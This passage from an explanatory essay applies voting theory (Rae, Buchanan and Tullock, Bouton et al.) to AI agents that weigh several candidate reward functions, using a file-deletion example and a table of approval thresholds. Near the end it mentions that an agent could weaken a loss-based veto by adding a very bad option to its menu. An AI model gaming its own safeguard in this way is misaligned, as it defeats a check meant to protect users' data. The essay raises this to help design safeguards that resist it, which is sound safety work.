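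For an agent, it may be more practical to stop a job once it scores worse than no job under either reward. Suppose a nightly job removes near-identical files, and it scored better than no job under both R1 and R2 when all of these files were accidental copies. The drive now holds near-identical drafts. Under ordinary inertia the job keeps running, because stopping it scores worse under R1. If every standing job has to pass the original test again each month, with no job as the default, this one stops at the next review because it fails under R2.

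Expiry dates only help if the state the agent returns to is still tolerable. They limit what the agent has started but don't stop the default itself from losing value, so people need to review the default separately and should do so before it has lost much. A fixed timetable also shouldn't let the agent save its proposals for the weeks just before a review.

### Acting without every candidate's approval

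The remaining way to reduce paralysis is to require fewer approvals. *In Search of Optimum "Relative Unanimity"* (Cebula and Kafoglis, 1986) draws on Rae's argument to model what a group loses when small minorities can block options. This loss rises as the rule requires more people to agree, so Cebula and Kafoglis weigh it against the benefits of wider agreement.

The counting model can illustrate that balance for candidate rewards. Suppose there are nine candidates, one of which is the true reward, and each is equally likely to approve or reject a proposal. Approval means a gain of 1 under that candidate, and rejection means a loss of some fixed size.

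| Approvals needed | Proposals that pass | Passed proposals that are worse than the default under the true reward | Best rule if a loss is |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 50% | 36% | 0.8 to 1.25 times a gain |
| 6 | 25% | 28% | 1.25 to 2 times a gain |
| 7 | 9% | 20% | 2 to 3.5 times a gain |
| 8 | 2% | 10% | 3.5 to 8 times a gain |
| 9 | 0.2% | 0% | More than 8 times a gain |

Unanimity is the best of these rules only if a typical loss is more than eight times a typical gain. With k independent candidates the threshold is k − 1, so with 20 candidates losses would have to be more than 19 times as large as gains. The ratio compares gains and losses under the same candidate, so the rewards don't need a common scale.

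Before anyone knows which proposals will come up, all candidates in this model have the same expected gain from any given rule. If losses are less than eight times as large as gains, requiring eight approvals instead of nine is itself a unanimous improvement. Similarly, Munger and Vanberg explain that Buchanan and Tullock thought citizens would usually agree unanimously to decide later questions by less than unanimity, because requiring full agreement takes so much effort and blocks so many useful decisions.

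But the model treats every loss as equally bad. A rule that requires eight approvals out of nine would let the agent wipe the drive if doing so were a loss under only one candidate, however large that loss. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) propose majority rule with veto power for groups that want to change the status quo only when nobody loses. A proposal passes if a majority votes for it and no one uses a veto, so a member can vote against it without blocking it.

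An agent could use the same distinction by counting a small loss as a vote against an act and a large loss as a veto. In the earlier example with a third reward, R3, Z's value of −0.01 under R3 would then no longer block it. Developers would have to define a large loss for each candidate. They could measure it as a share of the difference between that candidate's best and worst options, which doesn't depend on units or zero points. Deleting the drafts loses 6 under R2, whose values in the archive run from −6 to 10, so the loss is 37.5 per cent of the range. But if a new tool adds an option worth −10,000 under R2, the same loss falls to about 0.06 per cent of the range, and deletion no longer triggers a veto. The developers would have to fix the range in advance, or the agent could weaken a veto by adding a very bad option to its menu.
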